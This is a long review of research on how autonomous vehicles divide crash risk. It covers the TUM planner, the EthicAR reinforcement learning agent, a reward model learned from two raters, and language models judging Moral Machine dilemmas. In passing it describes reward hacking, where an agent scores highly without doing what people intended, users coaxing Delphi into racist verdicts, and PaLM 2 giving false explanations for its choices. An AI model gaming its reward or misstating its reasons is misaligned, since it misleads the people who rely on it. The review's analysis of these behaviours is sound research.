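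After Geisslinger removed people who answered any question in under two seconds, 247 participants remained. Their average weights were 53.5 percent for total risk, 34.7 percent for the worst-off and 11.7 percent for equality. For 80.6 percent of participants, some combination of weights reproduced all nine answers, compared with about 7 percent for sets of random answers. This is decent evidence that the three principles describe how most participants chose.

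The participants' answers are much weaker evidence of what society wants. About 80 percent of the participants were men, most were in their twenties, and most were German. They also disagreed, and the weights they gave to the worst-off ranged over about 85 percentage points. Geisslinger admits that an average of such views is a compromise and not a consensus, and suggests asking people next time whether they could accept a given setting.

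The survey's weights may also mean something different in the car. The survey questions used harm values unchanged, but the planner first raises them to the power γ. Participants who thought about chances of 20 or 80 percent may also have different priorities when the chances are one in a million.

Hölzer (2025) reports in *Enter Technico* that Paulo and Kirchmair have since written a book arguing that the public has to make these decisions, "like it or not". The planner would make that easier than most designs would, because it has few weights and a citizen could read them. But if the public voted only on three weights, the engineers would still set γ, the values of r and the maximum acceptable risk. Geisslinger doubts that regulators could make manufacturers use a particular algorithm. He proposes that they instead require companies to disclose how they meet ethical requirements, or test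 their vehicles in scenarios where the principles conflict.

### What happened in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger tested six versions of the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic scenes. Some scenarios replay recorded traffic, and others were designed by hand to be dangerous. The fair planner used the survey's weights, and three more planners each used a single principle. A selfish planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and a baseline planner had no risk term. None of the six had a maximum acceptable risk.

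The table shows the total harm from all simulated collisions. Since harm is the probability of a serious injury, each total is roughly the number of road users expected to be seriously hurt.

| Planner | Own car | All other road users | Vulnerable road users only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Least total risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
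| Equality | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner nearly halved the total harm and more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users, because avoiding a crash usually protects both sides.

Compared with the selfish planner, the fair one cut the harm to vulnerable road users by more than half, from 3.41 to 1.50, and raised the harm to its own car by 0.51. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the autonomous vehicle. The table shows that harm also shifted to people in other vehicles. Their harm, calculated by subtracting the figure for vulnerable road users from the figure for everyone outside the car, rose from 3.16 to 4.23, about twice the increase for the car itself.

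The planner that only minimised total risk protected vulnerable road users almost as well as the fair planner, and everyone else slightly better, so these results give little practical reason to add the other two principles. The equality principle on its own protected vulnerable road users best but left the car's occupants much worse off. The worst-off principle protected even vulnerable road users poorly, presumably because it gives severe harm the same weight whether it is likely or remote.

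Several of these differences amount to less than one serious injury in 2,000 scenarios, so another set of scenarios might reverse them. In the 2022 tests, which gave every principle the same weight, the calculated risks to other road users were clearly lower with the fair planner than with the selfish one, but the harm from actual collisions was similar. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

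The maximum acceptable risk had a larger effect than the choice between a fair and a selfish planner. Geisslinger added limits of different strictness to the fair planner:

| Maximum acceptable risk | Total harm |
|---|---|
| No limit | 15.21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14.13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12.00 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 12.73 |

The best limit prevented 3.21 units of harm, about ten times the difference between the fair and selfish planners' totals. It hardly changed how the harm was divided between the groups.

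The rise at the strictest limit probably comes from the simulation. The other road users follow fixed paths and never react, so a vehicle behind will drive into a car that slows down as a precaution. This also kept Geisslinger from testing the responsibility principle, since only the autonomous vehicle could avoid a crash. The scenarios are also far harder than normal traffic. In a 2023 competition on CommonRoad scenarios, the winning planners solved only 36 to 50 percent of the problems, so the table does not measure how often such a car would crash on a real road.

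### Risk from the other person's position

Suppose an autonomous vehicle overtakes a slower car through its blind spot and then cuts in. The vehicle has tracked the slower car for several seconds and can predict its path well, so it calculates a low risk. The other driver has only just noticed the vehicle and has little idea what it will do next. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, published in February 2026, argues that a fair planner should count the risk from both perspectives.

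The paper criticises the TUM planner for ignoring differences between the parties in how well each can predict the other and in how badly a crash would hurt each of them. The first criticism is sound, because the planner uses one collision probability for both parties. The second seems mistaken, because the planner's harm formula gives a cyclist and a car different harm values for the same collision.

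The study compared three planners in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 from recordings of a US motorway. The egoistic planner minimised the risk calculated from the car's own position. The altruistic planner minimised the risks calculated from everyone else's positions, and the collective planner minimised the average of the two. All three also tried to follow a given route at a given speed. The researchers ran the altruistic and collective planners with three settings for how uncertain other road users were about the car's next move, which made seven runs of each scenario.

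Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent, depending on the setting, and raised its own car's by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. At T-junctions, the egoistic planner tended to turn in front of an approaching vehicle, while the collective planner tended to let it pass. The car covered about 52 metres on average with either planner, so the collective planner hardly slowed it down. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put its own car at much greater risk without consistently making others safer than the collective planner did.

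Like the TUM results, this supports the idea that a car can protect others considerably while adding little risk to itself. But the percentages measure the same risk cost that the planners were minimising, and the study does not report how many simulated crashes each planner had. The researchers also set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, because models of how people predict an autonomous vehicle's behaviour are still at an early stage.

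That setting affects how boldly the car drives. In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the setting treated the car as predictable to others, and slowed down to use a larger gap when it did not. The researchers consider this socially acceptable behaviour, but accelerating into a gap would be dangerous if the software wrongly assumed that a cyclist had seen the car.

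### Whether a car can measure such small risks

Both studies depend on risk estimates that nobody has checked against real traffic. The limit that worked best in Geisslinger's tests was one in 100,000, and a planner can apply that limit only if it can distinguish a risk of one in 100,000 from one in 10,000. Probabilities this small come from the far edges of the predicted bell curves, where a small error in the curve's shape changes the result many times over.

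The TUM network's bell curves seem to have the wrong shape. They extend beyond the edge of the road, where no vehicle could be, and Geisslinger notes that this makes the planner underestimate the probability of a collision on the road itself. The 2026 study used the same network and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident, particularly about the first moments of a prediction. The study replaced such predictions with the simple assumption that the vehicle keeps its speed and rate of turn.

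The planner also leaves out some causes of crashes. Its probabilities cover uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not sensor errors such as missing a cyclist or misjudging the cyclist's position. In the simulations, the autonomous vehicle had the lowest calculated risk but suffered the most harm, largely because it could also hit the road boundary and fixed objects.

To choose between two trajectories, the planner only needs to rank their costs correctly. An error that inflates every risk by the same factor would not change how trajectories rank on the total-risk or equality costs, but it would change which ones stay within the maximum acceptable risk. Errors that affect one group more than another would also distort how the planner divides risk. For instance, if the network predicts cyclists' movements less accurately than cars', the planner can give cyclists too little room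 even if its formula is fair.

Road tests could reveal some of these errors. TUM (2023) announced that it would test the software in street traffic with its research vehicle EDGAR, but Geisslinger's dissertation still lists this as future work. The prototype was also too slow. It is supposed to plan again every tenth of a second, but on a laptop it needed about 2.7 milliseconds per trajectory, or more than a quarter of a second for a batch of 100. Estimating the risks took nearly all the extra time, and the ethical formula took about 0.1 percent of it. Geisslinger expects parallel processing and a faster programming language to solve the problem.

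## Training driving agents by reward, with and without human raters

The TUM planner calculates risks while the car is driving, and the prototype did this too slowly. Reinforcement learning moves that work into training, so the finished agent can drive without the calculation. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) wrote the moral part of the reward themselves, as a formula. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked two people to compare outcomes and trained a reward model on their answers.

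### Driving for reward under a limit on risk

Li and Okhrin's agent, EthicAR, stayed behind the cyclist while the comparison agents steered out to pass. It repeatedly chooses a target speed, a sideways position on the road and a time of up to two seconds to reach them. Conventional control software turns each choice into a smooth path and follows it.

Many driving agents learn from a single score in which danger is a negative reward. EthicAR has two scores. The reward covers ordinary driving goals such as keeping up speed and arriving, and a separate risk cost measures the danger to everyone on the road. In this method, called constrained reinforcement learning, the agent searches for a policy π (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) that solves:

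maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

Here J(π) is the agent's expected total reward on a trip, D(π) is its expected total risk cost, and η is the limit. Both totals weight later moments slightly less than earlier ones.

A multiplier, λ, enforces the limit by penalising risk. The agent tries to maximise J(π) − λ(D(π) − η), while the training program raises λ when the risk, D(π), is above the limit, η, and lowers it, though never below zero, when the risk is under the limit.

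Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent can drive boldly, for a reward of 40 and a risk score of 1.4, or cautiously, for a reward of 34 and a risk score of 0.4. The risk limit is 0.6.

| Multiplier λ | Score for bold driving | Score for cautious driving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.4 | 34.4 |
| 6 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| 8 | 33.6 | 35.6 |

When λ is 2, bold driving scores better than cautious driving. But it breaks the limit, so λ rises, and once λ passes 6 the agent switches to cautious driving.

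The designer therefore decides how much risk to allow, and training finds how heavily to penalize it. The cautious style uses only 0.4 of the 0.6 allowed. An agent that drove boldly on one trip in five and cautiously on the rest would average exactly 0.6 and earn an average reward of 35.2, compared with 34 for always driving cautiously. The agent thus gains by using all the risk it is allowed. The TUM planner's maximum acceptable risk rules out every trajectory that exceeds it, as long as a safer one exists. EthicAR's limit applies to an average over many trips, so it does not protect a cyclist who meets the car on a bold one.

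Someone also has to set the limit. Li and Okhrin tried limits of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.6 without linking them to any accepted level of danger. Li, Yuan and colleagues, who trained an agent to merge into traffic, calculated the limit from the risk preferences of the car's users. They argue that treating safety as another reward makes it hard to balance against other goals, and that the resulting agent may be too timid or too aggressive for its users. The drivers the agent merges in front of share the danger, but their preferences do not affect the limit.

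### What counts as risk

Li and Okhrin based their risk cost on the TUM planner's formula. They kept its terms for total risk, equality and protection of the worst-off, and weighted them equally. They left out responsibility, so the agent does not discount the safety of someone who crosses on red. They also trained a selfish version that is penalized only for the risk to its own car.

They changed how the formula estimates the probability of a collision. The program first checks whether the car's outline would overlap the other road user's outline if both followed their most likely paths. If not, the probability is zero. If so, the probability is:

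P = e^(−d²/2)

The distance d is the gap between the car's planned position and the other road user's predicted position, measured in standard deviations of the prediction. P is 0.61 at one standard deviation and 0.14 at two. If the prediction became twice as uncertain, a gap of two standard deviations would become a gap of one, and P would more than quadruple. But a cyclist whose position is less certain is not four times as likely to be in the car's way, so the results are better read as an index of danger than as real chances of injury.

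The overlap check matters more for the bicycle scene. Under the formula as the paper states it, passing a cyclist 20 centimetres away is penalised no more than passing two metres away, provided the predicted outlines never touch. EthicAR may therefore stay behind the cyclist more because of the oncoming traffic than because it has learned to leave the cyclist space.

Other details also affect who gets protection. The paper lists one set of injury coefficients for everybody, whereas the TUM planner has separate ones for people not enclosed by a vehicle. A cyclist's calculated harm is still higher because of their low mass, but not because they lack bodywork around them. EthicAR tracks the eight closest vehicles and at most four pedestrians and cyclists, so some people would be missing from its input at a busy crossing. It uses the same crash probability for both parties, so it is also open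 to the objection in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that a crash can look more likely from the other person's position.

### The price of hitting someone

The reward itself contains moral choices. EthicAR receives a one-time reward or penalty when a trip ends. MetaDrive, the simulator Li and Okhrin used, lists its default values for recorded traffic scenes in *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*.

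| Event | EthicAR | MetaDrive default |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving | +25 | +5 |
| Leaving the road | −15 | −5 |
| Hitting a vehicle | −10 | −1 |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | −15 | −1 |
| Hitting an object, such as a traffic cone | none listed | −1 |

Li and Okhrin's point values improve on defaults that treat a person the same as a traffic cone, but they have odd implications. Based on these points alone, an agent should hit another vehicle rather than leave the road, and it has no reason to leave the road rather than hit a pedestrian. A human driver would usually leave the road in both cases.

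The agent loses only slightly more points for hitting a cyclist than for hitting a vehicle, even though the penalty is one and a half times as large, because any crash also ends the trip and forfeits the 25 points for arriving. Just before the destination, the agent loses 35 points in total for hitting a vehicle and 40 for hitting a cyclist. Earlier in the trip, it also loses the points for speed and progress that it would have collected on the way, which brings the ratio even closer to one.

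None of these penalties depends on the car's speed or how many people it hit. EthicAR also uses the risk cost, which depends on speed and discourages danger before a crash happens. Still, Li and Okhrin give no ethical argument for the sizes of the penalties, and an engineer could easily choose such numbers just because they make training run smoothly.

MetaDrive also supplies a default safety cost for constrained training. Its documentation lists a cost of 1 for hitting a person, but the code printed there for the standard environment assigns a cost only for hitting vehicles or objects and for leaving the road. An agent trained with that code would receive no safety cost for hitting a person. EthicAR avoids this problem by using its own risk cost.

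### Replaying the rare dangerous moments

In recorded traffic, the risk cost is almost always close to zero, with occasional spikes. A random sample of an agent's experience would therefore contain few near misses, and an agent trained on it could learn to drive smoothly without learning what to avoid.

Agents like EthicAR store their past moments and train on them repeatedly. EthicAR chooses more often the moments that it predicted badly. For each one, the program compares the reward and the risk cost that the agent expected with what it learned afterwards, which gives two errors, δ_r and δ_c. The priority of the moment is:

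priority = w_r |δ_r| + w_c |δ_c|

The weights add up to 1, and the larger error gets the larger weight. If r is the ratio of the reward error to the cost error, kept between 0.2 and 5, then w_r = r / (1 + r) and w_c = 1 / (1 + r).

In an invented example, an ordinary moment has a reward error of 1 and a cost error of 0.2. The ratio is 5, so the priority is 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 0.2, or 0.87. A near miss has a reward error of 0.5 and a cost error of 4. The ratio is at its minimum of 0.2, so the priority is 1/6 × 0.5 + 5/6 × 4, or 3.42. If the program samples in direct proportion to priority, it replays the near miss about four times as often. It also reduces the influence of each replay to correct for the uneven sampling.

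Fan, Zhang and colleagues also address sparse cost signals in *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*. They too replay safety-related moments more often, and they report near-maximal safety on a range of driving and control tasks.

### Results in 75 recorded scenes

Li and Okhrin trained their agents on 1,300 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains traffic recordings from six US cities, and tested them on 75 others. For comparison, they removed the prioritised replay from one version and the memory of recent moments from another. The table shows the average risk to other road users.

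| Agent | Risk cost | Limit 1.0 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EthicAR | Ethical | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.071 |
| EthicAR | Selfish | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.099 |
| Without prioritised replay | Ethical | 0.134 | 0.139 | 0.165 |
| Without prioritised replay | Selfish | 0.176 | 0.128 | 0.154 |
| Without memory | Ethical | 0.166 | 0.145 | 0.213 |
| Without memory | Selfish | 0.129 | 0.137 | 0.158 |

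An agent with no risk cost scored 0.398. An agent that subtracted the risk cost from its reward, with no limit, scored 0.158 with the ethical cost and 0.164 with the selfish one. As in the TUM tests, most of the improvement came from considering risk at all.

Li and Okhrin say the selfish agents benefit others because of how vehicles interact, with smoother driving creating fewer hazards for nearby vehicles. That explanation depends partly on a simulator setting. According to MetaDrive's instructions, recorded vehicles cannot respond to the car unless the user turns on an option, and Li and Okhrin do not mention whether they did. The simpler explanation from the TUM tests, that avoiding a crash protects both sides, holds whether or not the option is on.

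With the full agent, the ethical cost put other road users at lower risk than the selfish cost did at every limit. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the results seem to vary considerably by chance. When the limit tightened from 1.0 to 0.6, the selfish agent's risk to its own car rose from 0.025 to 0.041, although the limit is meant to hold that risk down. Its risk to others rose and then fell, whereas Li and Okhrin describe only a fall. In the two weakened versions, the ethical cost left other road users worse off than the selfish one in five of the six comparisons. Li and Okhrin attribute this to those versions failing to learn properly. They may be right, since neither version kept reliably within the limit during training.

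They also conclude that protecting others makes the car itself safer. The ethical agent's own car faced a lower risk than the selfish agent's at two of the three limits (0.029 against 0.041 at the strictest) and a higher risk at the third. But constrained training only requires the selfish agent to keep its own risk under the limit, not to minimise it. The two risk costs also add up different things, so a limit of 0.6 may have been stricter for the ethical agent. A more informative test would compare who carries the risk when the agents complete the same trips in the same time.

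EthicAR drives defensively in all four scenes that Li and Okhrin describe in detail. In one, EthicAR has the right of way, with a cyclist on its right, when another car turns out in front of it. It moves slightly left to give the cyclist room and lets the other car in, while the agents with no risk cost and no prioritised replay hit that car. Although caution causes some delay, it makes everyone in these scenes safer, so the scenes hardly test how the agent would divide an unavoidable risk.

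The tables report risk instead of crashes or completed trips. The abstract of the November 2025 version, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, gives a more practical measure, reporting 25 to 45 percent fewer conflicts at matched task success across two benchmarks and five random seeds. Repeating the training with different seeds is the right way to address chance variation between runs.

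### A reward learned from two people

Anyone can read EthicAR's formulas and object to them. But the formulas can leave out things that people care about but find hard to write down, which is the main argument for learning the reward. The usual method, which *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarises, is to fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then train the agent to score highly with it. The risk is reward hacking, in which the agent scores highly without doing what people intended.

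Comparisons are easier to give than ratings, but each one carries little information (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023), so a reward model needs many of them. *Gen-Drive* (2024) learned a reward for driving scenes from comparisons and used a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images and text) to help label them, because a large set would have been too much work for people. Gao, Luan and colleagues (2024) had already used human feedback in three dilemmas in *Ethical Alignment Decision Making for Connected Autonomous Vehicle in Traffic Dilemmas*, and report that their system's choices moved closer to human preferences.

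Mbrice and colleagues' system, the Ethical Decision Head, takes over from a car's ordinary software when braking can no longer prevent a collision. It then chooses to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The team wrote 200 such scenarios and described each with 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each direction. They used 160 scenarios for training and the other 40 for testing. Each scenario is a single decision, so the agent doesn't drive or respond to what happens after its choice.

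Two people recruited from a general college population, neither with formal training in ethics, picked the more ethically appropriate outcome from each pair. The reward model learned from their answers using the formula from the bicycle example, with rewards in place of utilities.

In training, the agent's total reward was 0.7 times this learned reward plus 0.3 times a handwritten reward for basic safety. After training, the agent always takes the action it rates highest, so it can turn a slight preference into the same choice every time. If raters had preferred staying to swerving 55 percent of the time, a perfectly accurate reward model would score staying only 0.2 higher, but an agent following that model would always stay.

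Mbrice and colleagues scored the agent against a written rule of choosing the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties, and the agent matched it in 42.5 percent of test cases. When they trained the agent directly on a written reward, without the raters or the reward model, accuracy peaked at 90.3 percent. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most lives and that the agent learned this preference "faithfully".

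### Why the agent never swerved left

Strangely, the agent trained with human feedback did not swerve left in any of the 200 scenarios, and the result depends on this. Swerving left would have minimised casualties in 100 of them, staying on course in 60, and swerving right in 40. An agent that always swerved left would have been correct half the time, more often than the trained agent was on the test cases.

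The agent got 17 of the 40 test cases right, or 42.5 percent. If the test cases had the same mix as the full set, 20 of them called for a left swerve, and the agent got all 20 wrong. It must then have followed the casualty rule in 17 of the other 20, including at least five of the eight that called for a right swerve.

A preference for self-sacrifice does not easily explain why the agent swerves right but never left. Mbrice and colleagues report that the agent favoured self-sacrifice over saving the most lives in about half the scenarios, but swerving left was the correct answer in the same share of scenarios. They also mention omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from doing nothing. That could explain why an agent stays on course too often, but not why it swerves only to the right.

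The paper also defines the casualty rule inconsistently. Its description of the labels counts only pedestrians, while its abstract refers to total casualties. If only pedestrians count, a car that sacrifices its passengers to save pedestrians would usually be following the rule. The agent's departures from the rule would then be actions that hit more pedestrians, which is nearly the opposite of self-sacrifice. If passengers count too, self-sacrifice could break the rule, but only when the car carried more people than it spared.

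A fault in the training could produce the same pattern. Mbrice and colleagues found that the learned reward levelled off while the agent's results on the casualty measure kept getting worse. They describe this as overfitting to noise in the raters' answers, which would mean the model had not learned the raters' preferences faithfully. But the casualty measure would also get worse if the raters really wanted something else. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to test the reward model on comparisons it had not seen, and they report no such test.

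The fault could also sustain itself. If the raters compared outcomes the agent had produced, they would see no left swerves to approve once the agent stopped swerving left.

The 90.3 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is a peak from a training curve, while the 42.5 percent was measured at the end of training. It also cannot be a share of 40 test cases, since 36 correct answers would make 90 percent and 37 would make 92.5. The result does show that an agent can learn the rule from a suitable reward. But the comparison removed the raters and the reward model together, so it cannot show which one caused the failure.

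The team also trained an agent on what they call a Kantian rule, for which the correct answer was to stay on course in all 200 scenarios. Mbrice and colleagues present this only as a check that the training works, but it is a weak check because an agent could get a perfect score by ignoring its input. The rule is also a poor likeness of Kant's ethics, since it would require a car to stay on course even if the road to one side were empty. The team wrote a separate Kantian penalty that applies only to swerves that hit someone, but left it switched off by default.

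Finally, Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is about these two raters, and that two is very few for a reward model. They relate the finding to the gap that Bonnefon and colleagues found between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy. But the two raters judged what was ethically appropriate, not what they would buy. Most people who answered that kind of ethical question, in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys or on the Moral Machine, favoured saving more lives.

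### A study that could decide between the explanations

A larger study would need scenarios in which the explanations predict different answers. Sacrificing the passengers would require swerving in some scenarios and staying on course in others. The number of deaths would vary independently of who is sacrificed and whether the car swerves. Each scenario would also appear in mirror image, so that always swerving left would score no better than always swerving right.

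The study should also train one agent on feedback from a simulated rater, a program that always ranks the outcome with fewer casualties higher. This feedback is perfectly consistent, so any remaining aversion to the left must come from the training method.

| Explanation | What human raters would choose | What the agent with simulated raters would do |
|---|---|---|
| Raters reward self-sacrifice | Harm to the passengers, whether by swerving or staying | Swerve left when it should |
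| Raters have omission bias | Staying on course, whoever gets hurt | Swerve left when it should |
| The training method is at fault | Left as often as right in mirrored scenes | Still avoid swerving left |

Several hundred human raters would be enough. If 60 percent of people favour self-sacrifice in a given scenario, about 200 independent answers give an 80 percent chance of distinguishing that from an even split. Two raters who answer hundreds of questions each cannot replace them, because their answers show only what those two people think. The researchers should also train each agent several times from different random starts and test it on at least several hundred new scenarios, since an accuracy of 42.5 percent on 40 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 28 to 58 percent.

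Mbrice and colleagues do not report how many pairs the two raters compared or how often the raters chose each action. Reporting these figures could settle part of the question without recruiting anyone. If the raters picked the left swerve about as often as the right one when it would save the most people, their moral views do not explain why the agent never swerved left.

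## Asking language models to judge crash dilemmas

The agent that never swerved left got its values from two raters, whereas a language model learns from everyone whose writing went into its training. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Many texts, from court reports to forum posts about flatmates, contain moral opinions, and to predict them well the model has to learn which acts people tend to condemn. Developers then usually train it further on people's comparisons of its answers. If a user describes a crash and asks which of two outcomes is better, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and those probabilities determine its verdict.

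Language models learn the biases of the people who wrote their training text, along with their opinions. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and language models both tend to blame driverless cars.

### Delphi and its crowd

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, the language model mentioned earlier as an example of the bottom-up approach, in October 2021. Users typed in a description of an everyday act and got a verdict. Its verdict on "driving your friend to the airport without bringing your license" was "it is irresponsible". Its makers had trained it on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

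In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that Delphi agreed with crowdworkers on 92.8 percent of examples it had not seen, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4. The comparison overstates Delphi's advantage, because GPT-4's prompt included no examples of the kind of answer the crowd gave. When the prompt for GPT-3, an older model, included some, its agreement rose from 60.2 to 82.8 percent.

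Delphi also made mistakes that few people would make. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, its makers admitted that it struggled with unlawful acts, and they said that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but disapproved of spending $15 billion. After users got it to produce racist and pro-genocidal verdicts, the website added a disclaimer within days.

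To measure such biases, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3 percent of the statements overall, and with about 6 percent for socioeconomic groups such as poor or homeless people. Changing "have" to "should have" cut the overall figure to 0.2 percent. Delphi had apparently learned both that poor people are often denied their rights and that they should not be, and the wording determined which of these its answers reflected.

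Two repairs helped somewhat. Extra training on questions about identity and justice lowered the 1.3 percent to 0.7 percent. A hybrid version that checked Delphi's verdicts against ten written moral rules did 3.7 percent better on deliberately provocative questions and 2 percent worse on ordinary ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that ethics needs work "from both ends", using principles to correct crowdsourced judgments, and that Delphi is not ready to guide people's daily decisions.

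### Whether anyone should build such a model

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) call any model of this kind "unsafe at any accuracy". They argue that Delphi is normative whatever its makers intend, because a moral verdict prescribes how things ought to be. This seems too strong as a general claim, because Delphi could have worded its answers as predictions, such as "Most American crowdworkers would call this rude". But building a car to act on such a prediction would turn the prediction into a prescription, so the objection does apply to vehicles.

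Critics also object to averaging people's moral judgments. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average guess is close to the truth because there is a true weight to estimate. Moral questions have no such measurement to check answers against, and the average view can be a prejudice. In some parts of Europe, most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could learn the same hostility. Societies have abandoned such views through argument, and a model's verdict does not encourage people to argue.

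Their third concern is accountability. The crowdworkers cannot know what verdicts a model will produce from their answers, and no particular person holds the resulting opinion. Someone injured by a car that followed such a verdict would have no one to argue with. The principles that Jiang and colleagues add may reduce prejudice, but they do little to make anyone accountable.

As an alternative, Talat and colleagues point to the seat belt, which saves lives without any understanding of ethics. The comparison is limited because a motion planner, unlike a seat belt, has to divide risk between people, such as a cyclist and an oncoming driver, whether or not anyone calls that ethics. A manufacturer can have named people choose the planner's weights and defend them in public, instead of leaving the choice to a model.

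### Nine effects and one distance

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) turned the Moral Machine website's pictures into text to compare language models with people on crash dilemmas. A program randomly generated 50,000 scenarios. Unlike Delphi, which judged single acts, the models had to choose between two cases that described who would die and who would survive. The prompt asked which case was "better for autonomous driving" and told the model to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2".

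The scenarios vary the same nine factors as the original experiment. For each factor, Takemoto calculated the average marginal component effect, which is the change in a group's chance of being spared when that factor changes, averaged over everything else in the scenarios.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car must hit either a young group or an old one in each of 1,000 scenarios. In half of them the young survive if the car stays on course, and in the other half they survive only if it swerves. The model saves the young in 480 of the first 500 and 320 of the second 500. It therefore spares the young in 80 percent of scenarios and the old in 20 percent, so the effect of youth is 0.80 − 0.20, or 0.60. The actual figure for the website's visitors was 0.49.

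The same answers show a preference for staying on course. The car stayed in 480 cases of the first kind and 180 of the second, or 66 percent of all cases, so the effect of staying is 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32. This preference does not distort the age effect, because it helped the young in half of the scenarios and hurt them in the other half.

Nine effects make a list of nine numbers for each model, and the human answers make another. The distance between the lists is:

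D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m₁ to m₉ are the model's effects and h₁ to h₉ are the human ones. An invented example with three factors shows what leads to a better score under the formula.

| Effect | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young over old | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| More people over fewer | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| High status over low | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Distance from people | | 0.22 | 0.30 |

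Model B matches people's preferences exactly, except that it ignores social status. Model A counts as the better match, even though it exaggerates two of the three preferences and matches people only in how readily it saves executives over criminals.

### False reasons and firm answers

Takemoto tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which are all old models now. The preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to those of humans, and PaLM 2's were furthest away. Most of the models favoured people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as the website's visitors did. Sparing women over men was among the three strongest preferences of both GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, but it is a mild preference in humans. All the models except Llama 2 slightly preferred to save less fit people over fitter ones, the reverse of the human preference.

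PaLM 2 also had a slight tendency to save the smaller group. When Takemoto asked for a reason, the response was often that fewer people would die, when in fact more would. The same explanation appeared for choices between groups of equal size. Such explanations are not evidence of how the model chose, but the mistake suggests that some apparent moral preferences are counting errors.

GPT-4's effects were stronger than the human ones on several factors, but this does not quite show that language models are more uncompromising than people, as Takemoto suggests they may be. About one in four human choices went against the young, largely because people disagree with one another. GPT-4's answers all come from one model, so even a slight preference can produce an effect close to 1 if the model applies it every time.

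*Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) reports that switching off random parts of a model while it answers makes it less certain about Moral Machine dilemmas and brings it closer to human preferences. Suppose a model's effect for youth is 0.9. If it answered at random a third of the time, the effect would fall to 0.6, much nearer to the human effect of 0.49, even though the model judged no dilemma better. Part of the reported improvement could therefore come from randomness shrinking the effects, though admitting uncertainty may still be a virtue in hard cases.

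### Larger models come closer, slowly

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) repeated the test in January 2026 with 75 model configurations. The models included versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude, and ranged from 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable weights in the network). Ordinary models judged 10,000 scenarios each. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, judged 5,000 each because they take longer.

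Distance from people fell as model size rose, roughly as D ∝ S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large is therefore about 21 percent closer to people, and halving the distance takes a thousandfold increase in size. The table is calculated from the study's published coefficients. The middle column uses the simplest fit, and the last column uses one that also includes reasoning and release date.

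| Parameters | Predicted distance | Change in distance with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.39 | −30% |
| 10 billion | 1.11 | −20% |
| 100 billion | 0.89 | −9% |
| 1 trillion | 0.71 | +4% |

Reasoning helps small models most, and its predicted benefit disappears at around 550 billion parameters. The estimate for the largest models is uncertain, so the 4 percent increase is not reliable evidence that reasoning harms them.

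Size explains only half of the variation in distance (on a logarithmic scale), and the distances vary more among small models than among large ones. Newer models were no closer to people than older ones of the same size, but 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend had little time to appear. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are outside estimates because their makers do not publish them.

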